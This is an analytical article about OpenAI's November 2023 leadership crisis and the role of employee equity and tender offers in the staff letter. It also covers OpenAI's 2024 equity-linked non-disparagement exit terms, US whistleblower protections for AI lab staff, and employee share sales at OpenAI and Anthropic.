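Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a group of investors who planned to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. The sale was in its final stages when the board fired Altman, and The Information reported that it had been due to close as early as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell their shares expected the sale to be canceled or to go ahead only at a lower price.

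Other buyers reacted in the same way. The week before, sellers were offering blocks of OpenAI shares at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion. This market dried up on Friday with hundreds of millions of dollars of deals still pending, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Altman's dismissal also threatened a second tender, planned for early 2024, in which early investors could have sold their shares.

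By Saturday night the Thrive tender looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Employees who followed the news could therefore connect Altman's return with their share sale more than a day before the letter. After he returned, The Information reported that the deal was back on track at the same valuation. OpenAI later invited former employees to take part too.

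If current employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. Most people would find that hard to give up, but the staff had much more at stake overall. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion, or 25 times the size of the tender. Sutskever's vested stake alone was worth $4 billion, according to text messages between executives cited in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026).

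Even without the tender, staff would have had a large financial reason to save the company, so the argument that money brought Altman back doesn't depend on it. But the tender made the possible loss more immediate, because it gave staff a price, a likely date and a buyer who might withdraw. An employee who didn't expect to sell her units for years could ignore a fall in their value, but she may already have made plans for the cash she expected in December. This plausibly made some people more willing to sign the letter calling for Altman's return.

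### What Microsoft offered for lost equity

Whether staff would have lost their equity by leaving OpenAI depended on Microsoft. Nadella confirmed the estimate of roughly $25 billion in a deposition and discussed it again at the trial in 2026. According to The American Bazaar, he said the sum would have covered the salaries, stock packages and "equity expectations" of Altman, his leadership team and many other employees. Divided equally among 770 people, it would be about $32 million each, though senior staff would surely have received far more than recent hires.

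That was Microsoft's internal estimate of the cost, not an offer that employees could accept. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match OpenAI staff's compensation, but some staff doubted it would, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report. One employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to pay for the equity they would lose, according to Wccftech's account of the same report. Staff also expected that if they left, the tender would be cancelled and their equity would become worthless.

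Analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote that Microsoft would probably replace the staff's "now worthless" profit participation units with its own stock, vesting over several years. They expected packages of more than $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for several years. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly promised to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned. His offer referred to "OTE", or on-target earnings, which usually means a year's expected pay, so it might not have replaced shares that someone had built up since 2018.

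The promise of a job was much firmer. The signatories told the board that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone at OpenAI, as Windows Central reported in *Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees*. An employee could therefore threaten to leave without much fear of unemployment. She had good reason to make the threat but also to hope she would never have to carry it out, because if she left, she might lose most of her wealth and have to trust a verbal promise to get it back.

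### The case that money drove the letter

Several current and former OpenAI employees described the open letter as a bargaining tactic when Business Insider interviewed them a few weeks later. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) repeats some of their remarks. A former employee who was still in touch with staff called the letter's threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". An employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

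The second remark comes closest to a signatory admitting that money mattered. It deserves some weight because people rarely volunteer an unflattering motive for something their colleagues consider noble. But it comes from one anonymous employee out of 770, and people who talk to reporters after a dispute may be more cynical about it than those who stay quiet.

The employees also made clear that they did not want to work at Microsoft. One called it "the biggest and slowest" of the large technology companies, and insiders said staff would have looked for jobs at other start-ups. This is good evidence that the signatories wanted to restore OpenAI and were using the move to Microsoft as a threat, but weaker evidence about why they wanted to restore it. Someone with no shares might still have preferred her own team and projects to a job at a company that had just frozen salaries.

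People with a great deal to lose may have started the letter. Business Insider reported that a group of longtime employees drafted it, and that they had the most influence and the most money at stake. The editor of Fortune had heard that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors helped draft it. However, the longest-serving employees had also worked with Altman the longest, so they probably had the strongest personal ties to him as well as the largest holdings.

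The timing of the staff protest is weak evidence of a financial motive, though it is often the main argument for one. Staff protested within three days of Altman's dismissal because they were protesting the dismissal. They would have done so just as quickly whether they cared about money, about Altman or about how the board had treated them. The timing would be informative if OpenAI had faced a similar dispute with no sale pending and staff had not protested, but there is no such case.

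The three disappointed sellers also add little on this point, because they were former employees and could not threaten to resign. Their comments are evidence that informed people expected the dismissal to cut the share price, so current employees likely expected the same. The comments don't show whether current employees signed for that reason.

### Other reasons to sign

#### The board did not explain itself

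The directors had more complaints about Altman than they shared with staff. Toner testified by video at the 2026 trial that there was "no one single cause", and that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). In a deposition that jurors also saw, McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and worries that senior leaders had raised (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them.

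Sutskever had set out much of this in a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The staff therefore had only one sentence of explanation, with no examples. Even Nadella, whose company had invested billions in OpenAI, testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour.

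The directors might have had trouble giving a fuller explanation. Sutskever said under oath that Murati supplied many of the memo's examples and most of its screenshots. He had not checked her accounts with the people named in them, because "it didn't occur to me". A director who published those claims on Friday evening would have faced questions he could not answer from first-hand knowledge. Sutskever now thinks the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

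In their letter, which WIRED printed in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, the signatories stressed their work on AI safety and the company's leading position in the field. They told the directors that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". An employee with no equity could have reached this view from that weekend's events. Their complaints didn't mention money, but people put their most respectable reasons in an open letter, so this is weak evidence that they weren't thinking about it.

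#### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives met the directors and told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, and he thinks she put it even more bluntly.

Her answer makes sense as a reading of OpenAI's purpose. The nonprofit exists to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and closing the company could conceivably serve that aim. Sutskever accepted this for "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but said that for him the answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No'". To employees, her answer meant that a director was willing to consider an outcome in which they lost their jobs, projects and savings together.

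Money is hard to separate from the other motives mainly because fear that the company would collapse was partly fear for the value of its shares. An employee who signed the letter and honestly says she wanted to save OpenAI may not know how much of her motivation came from the work and how much from her equity.

#### Loyalty and pressure from colleagues

Pachocki and the researchers who left with him resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. Leaving was expensive at that point, so loyalty or principle explains their choice better than it explains the choice of someone who signed the employee letter on Monday afternoon. They could perhaps have expected Altman to start a new company and give them shares in it, but they still gave up a definite benefit for an uncertain one, which the signatories never had to do.

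Loyalty among the rest of the staff is harder to gauge. Employees told Business Insider that they had no cult-like attachment to Altman. They may also have heard a one-sided account of events. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." If the reports were right, the people with the strongest interest in the outcome were explaining events to employees while the board said almost nothing.

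Some employees felt pressured to sign. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared the result to communist elections in which the Party won 99 per cent of the vote. He reasoned that if Altman came back, nobody would want to be among the few who had not asked for him. The commenter admitted that he had no data about OpenAI, but his explanation fits the last hundred people who signed better than the first hundred.

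By Monday evening, employees risked very little by signing the letter. The signatories had written only that they "may choose to" resign, Microsoft had promised them jobs, and OpenAI could hardly punish more than 700 people. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of any strong motive, whether greed or devotion. Many people probably signed for several mild reasons at once.

### Sutskever's vote and his reversal

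Sutskever's motives are better documented than those of any other signatory. He helped remove Altman on Friday and asked for his return on Monday. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified in May 2026, as Calcalist reported. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as telling the court that he had put his life into OpenAI and "simply cared for it".

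In the October 2025 deposition, Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had been concerned on the Saturday about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," Sutskever replied. His own lawyer then told him not to say what the equity had been worth. The text messages that later put it at $4 billion make his answer harder to accept. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave it. By the time of the trial his stake was worth about $7 billion, and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

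His actions are better evidence than his denial. He was one of OpenAI's largest holders, yet he voted to remove its chief executive weeks before a tender offer, so a large holding does not reliably make people protect the share price. He had been considering the idea for at least a year, despite having a stake worth $4 billion or the prospect of one, and was waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman.

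However, Sutskever did not expect the staff to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. If he thought that OpenAI would carry on much as before, he may not have believed that he was risking his fortune. His vote would then be weak evidence of how he would choose between money and principle. By Monday the danger to the company was plain, and he changed sides. He may have done so to protect his life's work, his $4 billion, or both.

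One part of his testimony slightly favours the first explanation. He was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic, which might have saved some of the value of OpenAI's equity. Asked why, he said he just didn't want it. That sounds like attachment to a particular organisation, although he may also have doubted that a merger would help his holdings.

The trial did not settle the question for anyone else. Lawyers got Brockman to acknowledge shares worth around $30 billion, and Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, to confirm that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Those are 2026 values, when OpenAI was worth about ten times as much as in 2023, so we can't infer from them what either man stood to lose that weekend. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, and did not have to decide why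 staff had signed the letter, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### What could separate the motives

The total number of signatures limits how much large holdings could have mattered. Suppose half of OpenAI's 770 employees had a lot of equity and half had little, 385 in each group. When the count reached 700, about 70 people had not signed. Even if all of them had little equity, 315 of the 385 employees in that group had signed, or 82 per cent. With 740 signatures, the figure would be at least 92 per cent.

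The theory that only people with large holdings wanted Altman back cannot explain this. Those people could still have started the letter, with the rest following. The order in which people signed, matched with what each owned, would therefore be more informative than total signing rates for large and small holders. If the first hundred names belonged mostly to people with large vested holdings, and employees hired a month before the dismissal did not sign until the afternoon, money would look more important.

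Length of service would confuse the result, because people who joined early tend to have both more equity and closer ties to Altman. If the tender required a minimum period of service, comparing employees who qualified with those who had joined slightly too late would reduce this problem. OpenAI presumably knows how much equity each employee held, and whoever ran the letter may have recorded when each signature came in, but there is no sign that anyone has combined this information.

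Private messages would also help. The documents from *Musk v. OpenAI* include texts between executives, who discussed equity because Microsoft was working out how much it would have to replace. They reveal far less about what other employees were telling their friends. A confidential survey soon after the dispute could have asked staff what they would have done if the sale had been guaranteed. A survey now would be less reliable because their memories of that weekend may have changed over the years.

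The board could have run a rough version of the test at the time. If the buyers had promised on Saturday to buy at the $86 billion valuation no matter who led OpenAI, and the staff had still revolted, it would be hard to blame the revolt on the tender. But the buyers had little reason to make this promise. Thrive was already an investor in OpenAI, and Fortune named it among the firms that could lose everything if Altman stayed at Microsoft.

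### Why legal authority was not enough

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to appoint and remove its officers, but they could not make researchers stay, and most of the company's value depended on those researchers. If 700 employees left, the board would still control the models and the name but would have hardly anyone to develop the next version.

The possible merger with Anthropic offered the board a way to replace OpenAI's leadership, but Microsoft, which was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff, could probably have blocked it. GeekWire found that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it approval rights over mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. A Microsoft executive testified that these rights also covered the 2025 restructuring, so they were presumably in force in 2023.

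Investors added to the pressure. Some were considering suing the directors, according to *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023). Others thought about writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. The South China Morning Post reported that this seemed designed to force the board out by making it harder for OpenAI to raise more money. The directors did not answer to these investors, but they had to think about how OpenAI would pay for its computing the following year.

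The board could have refused to move and let the company fail. Toner's remark to the executives suggests that she, at least, did not rule it out. But a board can use the threat of closing a company as a last resort only if closing it would stop the work. Microsoft's offer made closure much less attractive as a way of making AI safer, because the same researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders, and the nonprofit would have had no say over it.

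After Sutskever signed, the three independent directors could still outvote him, but they had lost the person best placed to defend their decision. He was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and much of their case rested on a memo he had written. The remaining directors were now asking staff to trust a judgement that its main advocate inside the company no longer wanted to enforce.

Altman did not get everything he wanted in the negotiation that followed. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman were not on the new board, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, worried that Altman's future would depend on Summers, whom he called "smart but so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept this because he wanted to save the company.

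Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board but had considerable influence over who joined it. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, and WIRED reports that they vetoed at least two. Nadella described their input as suggestions. When Altman texted to ask whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella replied "No". Scott gave another candidate a "strong no".

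Microsoft's job offers made the threat of mass resignation believable. Nadella testified that he made them because staff were already planning to quit together, according to California Insider, and he had told lawyers earlier that the worst outcome would be for staff to join a competitor. He was fairly open about his commercial motives. The venture capitalists told reporters that they wanted to protect their investment.

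Toner and McCauley later wrote in The Economist, as quoted by TIME, that companies' promises to regulate themselves will not hold "under the pressure of immense profit incentives". Their own defeat supports this. Investors and Microsoft had clear financial reasons to want Altman back, and they needed employees who were willing to leave. Whether money motivated those employees made no difference to the investors and Microsoft, or to the board's chances.

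## How did OpenAI use vested shares to restrain departing staff, and what protects them now?

Employees who left OpenAI on their own were in a much weaker position than those who threatened to resign together in November 2023, when Microsoft had promised them jobs. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped this demand within days of the news site Vox reporting it. Former staff can now speak more freely, but they still depend largely on OpenAI keeping its word, because US whistleblower laws don't explicitly protect equity.

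### What the exit papers required

OpenAI sent departing employees a separation letter and a general release, a contract in which an employee gives up legal claims against the company. Employers often pay severance in return for a release. At OpenAI, employees who signed merely kept their vested profit participation units. Business Insider quotes Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, calling a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

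Employees had to sign the release within 60 days to keep their units, according to a passage of the letter that Hasnain reproduces from Vox. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and make a decision that could cost millions of dollars.

The agreement's non-disparagement term barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. A secrecy term barred them from even acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former researcher was quiet because she had no complaints or because she had signed.

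The secrecy term also made it harder for departing staff to act together, because they could not easily find out whether earlier leavers had refused to sign or what had happened to them.

Under another clause, employees who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", or in any other sale of units that OpenAI arranged, according to exit papers that CNBC saw in June 2024. Those who signed still had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", so the company could reconsider their eligibility before each sale, years after they left.

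The founding documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI employees' equity gave OpenAI similar powers. Several passages gave OpenAI wide discretion to take back former employees' units or stop them from selling.

### Why a ban on selling can work like confiscation

A former employee who can't sell her units still owns them, but they may be worth little to her. In mid-2024 OpenAI had no profits to pay out and no plans to go public, and CNBC judged it too expensive for anyone to acquire. Former employees could therefore get cash only through sales that OpenAI organised or approved.

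Suppose her units would fetch $2 million in a tender offer, but OpenAI bars her from every sale. She sees a 50 per cent chance of selling at the same price after a stock market listing in five years, and otherwise expects nothing. If she discounts future money by 10 per cent a year, the units are worth about $600,000 to her today. The ban has cost her about 70 per cent of their value, even though she keeps all her units. The less likely she thinks she is ever to sell, the closer the loss gets to 100 per cent.

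OpenAI's value rose about tenfold between 2023 and 2026, so a former employee who missed the 2023 sale but could sell in 2026 would have done very well, though she could not have known this when she left. The rise also made the threat more powerful over time, because a former employee who had kept quiet for two years had far more to lose by speaking out in the third year.

Barring someone from tender offers is also easier for a company to defend than cancelling their units. A person can sue to recover cancelled units, but to challenge exclusion from a tender offer they have to show that the company owed them a chance to sell, and staff at private companies generally have no such right. The company can also truthfully say that it has never taken anyone's vested equity.

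Former employees who had signed still got worse terms than current staff. In at least two tender offers, they could sell up to $2 million, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. They also typically had to sell months later. Under that $2 million limit, a former employee with $10 million in units would need five tenders to sell them all, and OpenAI aimed to hold only about one a year.

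OpenAI put former employees who had joined competitors in a separate group that could sell only in private deals with OpenAI or buyers it had approved. The company said the law required it to give everyone in a tender the same information, which had included detailed finances and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. This is a reasonable explanation for keeping competitors' staff out of the tender, but it doesn't explain the $2 million limit for other former employees.

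OpenAI told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had received offers at the same price, whatever they had signed when they left. If true, this would mean OpenAI had not used the ban against people who refused to sign, but the exit papers made those people ineligible, so the statement may not cover them. An equal price also doesn't help with units above the limit.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

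Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). By his own account, it made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he could discuss the agreement without breaking it.

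He kept the equity because OpenAI backed down once the press reported the policy. But when he refused, he had good reason to expect to lose it and no prospect of a reward for speaking out. His decision is therefore strong evidence that he cared more about being free to criticise OpenAI than about the money.

Kokotajlo's case is poor evidence of how departing staff usually responded, because it would look much the same whether the policy silenced nearly everyone who had something to say or only a few people. Nobody has published a count of how many signed, and some of them may have had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway.

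### What the executives knew

Vox published its first report on Friday, May 17, 2024. According to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), departing employees had to either give up what might be millions of dollars they had already earned or agree not to criticise the company. On Saturday, Sam Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never taken any back. He apologised for the provision, saying he "did not know this was happening" and should have, as Gizmodo reported.

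The following Wednesday, Vox published documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim that he had not known about the powers over former employees' units. He had signed the holding company's founding documents, which contained those powers, on April 10, 2023. Chief executives sign many long documents without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and that the delay was his fault. But Kwon had himself signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. By his own account, OpenAI also knew about the problem for roughly a month before Vox reported it, including much of the time when Kokotajlo was deciding whether to give up his equity.

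Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units is only mildly comforting, because the company would not have needed to carry out the threat if departing staff complied.

### How OpenAI changed its terms

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not. It released them from their non-disparagement terms unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson told CNBC.

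Some former staff still worried about the sale of their units. One wrote to OpenAI in late May to ask when it would exclude people from tender offers, and whether it would ever force former employees to sell at fair market value. He had received no answer when he spoke to CNBC. A forced sale, even at a fair price, ends a person's share in later growth. Someone who had to sell $2 million of units at the 2023 valuation would have missed a gain of roughly $18 million by 2026, before allowing for dilution from new shares.

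Later in June, after CNBC reported on the different limits, OpenAI told its shareholders that current and former employees would have the same sales limit and could sell at the same time. This removed the two most obvious penalties for leaving, but it was a change of company policy, which later management could presumably reverse.

The policy also damaged OpenAI's standing with employees who had not yet left. One who resigned in early June wrote in an internal channel that he had been "shocked and angered" by the news and that his trust in the company's leaders was "completely broken". If most staff had also been unaware of the exit terms, the terms could not have made them more cautious until they left and read the papers.

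### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

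The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. The first was to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a culture that tolerates open criticism. The last commitment was not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

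The letter came out less than two weeks after OpenAI had released its former staff. Some of them may have felt able to sign only because of the release, but the scandal could also have prompted them to write the letter. The way people signed is more informative, though with so few people it is only suggestive. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. Current staff still had jobs and unvested shares to lose, which the release did not protect.

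### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful reports. They also objected that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC.

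These allegations raised a different problem from the one Kokotajlo had faced. A promise not to criticise a company in public is often lawful, but an agreement that keeps people from reporting possible violations to the SEC can be illegal even if the company never enforces it.

### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them that June. Former employees who had signed such terms were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

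If his account is right, someone who refused Anthropic's terms lost severance pay that the company had not owed her before, whereas at OpenAI she stood to lose pay she had already earned. Money offered for silence can still influence people, but it is much easier to refuse because refusing leaves them no poorer. McCandlish's statement was also a voluntary promise, made only after people on the forum had raised the issue.

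### What the law protects now

The four sets of rules most relevant to AI lab staff differ widely in whom they cover and what those people can report.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they can report | Where they can report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (in force) | Anyone, including staff of private companies | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 (in force) | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders and violations of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |
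| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities or managers |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill before Congress) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |

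SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) explains that the SEC can act against the wording of an agreement without proving that it stopped someone from reporting. The SEC has also applied the rule to private companies, such as Monolith Resources, an energy company it fined in 2023 over separation agreements that made staff give up SEC whistleblower rewards. However, a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous has no securities violation to report unless the company has also misled investors.

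Now that Anthropic is public, as it has been since November 2026, its employees could seek protection under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they reported that the company had misled shareholders about the safety of its models. OpenAI's staff would gain the same protection if OpenAI went public.

Of the three laws in force, only SB 53 was written with AI safety in mind. It forbids contracts and policies that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer outside the safety teams might discover such a risk and not qualify as a covered employee, and the definition of that term doesn't mention former employees or contractors. Other California laws still protect employees who report ordinary violations.

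### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he linked the bill to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, a sponsor will have to introduce it again.

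Under the bill, an employee first complains to the Department of Labor. If the department has not decided within 180 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her, but not that it was the only reason. This helps her because companies can usually give another reason. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

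The bill would protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove that phrase. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could cite almost any response in its defence. They advocate stronger whistleblower laws, but their objection seems sound, because disputes at AI labs are often about whether a safeguard is good enough, and many complaints would therefore depend on this phrase.

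Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and neither SB 53 nor the bill would have protected him in doing so. Neither would protect someone who spoke to a journalist, even if she had already gone to a regulator without result. The bill would stop a company from using a contract to take away the rights it creates, but those rights cover only official and internal reports. A lifelong promise not to criticise the company in public could therefore remain binding.

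Congress could also weaken California's SB 53. A House draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would move California's frontier safety rules to the federal level, according to the office of one of its authors. The effect on SB 53's whistleblower protections is unclear.

### Whether these protections cover equity

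None of the four lists equity among the things an employer must restore. A threat to cancel an employee's shares for contacting the SEC would very probably violate Rule 21F-17, but the employee would get no compensation under the rule if the company carried it out. Sarbanes-Oxley's broad "make whole" standard gives a court more room to count lost shares. SB 53 forbids retaliation in general terms.

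The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* appears to protect vested shares better than unvested ones. The bill would forbid discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which could plausibly cover a company that cancels a former employee's shares or bars her from a tender offer because she went to a regulator. Gitau and colleagues also think she could probably recover vested equity under the bill as written.

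Unvested shares are harder to protect. Under the bill, an employee who wins her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. But courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts as back pay, and one recently held, in *Shah v. Skillz*, that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues propose adding equity to the definition of back pay.

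The difference could be very large at Anthropic, where engineers report a median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose the company dismisses the hypothetical Anthropic employee for a protected report, and she earns $280,000 a year in cash. About $170,000 of her options, valued at the IPO price, were vesting each month, so a year without work costs her about $2.3 million. Double back pay based on cash alone would give her $560,000, about a quarter of her loss. If back pay included the options at their current value, she would receive about $4.6 million.

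A court that reinstated her might also restore her lost vesting, which would close much of the gap. But she has to decide whether to report before she knows what a court will do. This uncertainty most strongly deters the senior employees with the largest grants, who are also among the most likely to know about a serious problem.

### Whether a lab could still take back vested shares

OpenAI's 2024 promise concerned vested PPUs, which it replaced with ordinary stock in 2025. Nobody appears to have published the full terms of that stock, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept a right to cancel vested shares or to buy them back against the holder's wishes. Using such a power would hurt OpenAI after the reaction in 2024, especially while it competes with other labs for researchers. Still, former employees would be safer with a contract that ruled it out.

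Anthropic's staff have less to fear from exclusion from share sales, because once the restrictions after the listing end, they can sell through a broker without the company's permission. US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover some bonuses and share awards from executives after serious accounting errors, but the rule does not cover ordinary employees or criticism of the company. Share plans at many companies also let the employer cancel awards for misconduct. There are no public reports of Anthropic using such a clause against a critic, though it listed only recently.

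## Do share sales and stock market listings bind staff or free them to leave?

Share sales give employees a reason to stay until the sale, and the cash then makes it easier for them to afford to leave. Companies hold these sales mainly to keep staff. At Anthropic, the wait for a payout seems to have kept turnover low up to the listing, but this may change during 2027, when long-serving employees become free to sell most of their shares.

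### The main sales since 2023

Staff and early investors at OpenAI and Anthropic cashed out about $14 billion in the five years to June 2026, according to an estimate by The Information summarised in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). OpenAI had held at least eight share sales by then, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. A buyback in August 2026 added about $7 billion.

| Sale | Company valuation | Amount sold | Who could sell | Limit per person |
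|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff to SoftBank, December 2024 | $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | Current and former staff with grants more than two years old | $10 million, but only $2 million guaranteed to former staff |
| Anthropic buyback, May 2025 | $61.5 billion | Several hundred million dollars | Current and former staff with two years' service | 20% of holdings, up to $2 million |
| OpenAI staff to investors, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff with two years' service | Unclear |
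| Anthropic staff to investors, April 2026 | $350 billion before new money | $4.66 billion | Current and former staff with one year's service | Unclear |
| OpenAI buyback, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Current and former staff | Unclear |

*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reported that about 400 people qualified for the SoftBank sale, when OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees. They held $2 billion of eligible stock, and SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of it at $210 a share. Current and former employees now had the same limit of $10 million each, but if holders offered more than SoftBank had agreed to buy, only former employees would have their sales cut. OpenAI had promised six months earlier to treat both groups equally.

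Some websites give a valuation of $150 billion for the October 2025 sale, which can't be right because a year earlier SoftBank had paid a price that implied $157 billion. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) lists SoftBank, Thrive Capital and Dragoneer among the planned buyers. SoftBank had recently bought $1 billion of employee shares in a separate deal, at a valuation of $300 billion.

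Two people told reporters that OpenAI itself bought its employees' shares in August 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* (2026). In a leadership dispute, a board whose company is the buyer could promise staff that their sale will go ahead even if it dismisses the chief executive, which OpenAI's board could not do in 2023. The company would still need money to buy the shares, though, and OpenAI raises much of its money from investors who might object to the dismissal.

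### How the next sale holds people

Suppose an employee has worked at OpenAI for twenty months, owns $3 million of vested shares, and gets an offer from another company. If she resigned now, she would never qualify under the two-year rule of the 2025 sale. Staying four more months would give her access to that sale and probably to later ones. The rule therefore ties her to the company even though she has already earned the shares.

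After two years, an employee can leave and still sell her shares. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, a competitor. Goldman pointed out that they seemed to qualify for the SoftBank sale if they still owned OpenAI shares. Anthropic would not comment on whether any of its employees took part. A pending sale gives employees who have passed the two-year mark a reason to stay only if they doubt that OpenAI will invite them to sell after they leave, or expect to be allowed to sell less.

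Companies try to keep staff by letting them sell shares for cash. Wealth that exists only on paper can frustrate staff, and Wilson notes that they may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any to pay the bill. Someone who needs cash for a tax bill or a house could get it from a rival's signing bonus, and a share sale removes that reason to leave.

Regular sales at rising prices also encourage employees to wait for the next one. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between the SoftBank sale and the August 2026 buyback. The price of each share rose by less because the company issued new shares, but an employee who had seen several sales had good reason to expect a higher price the next year.

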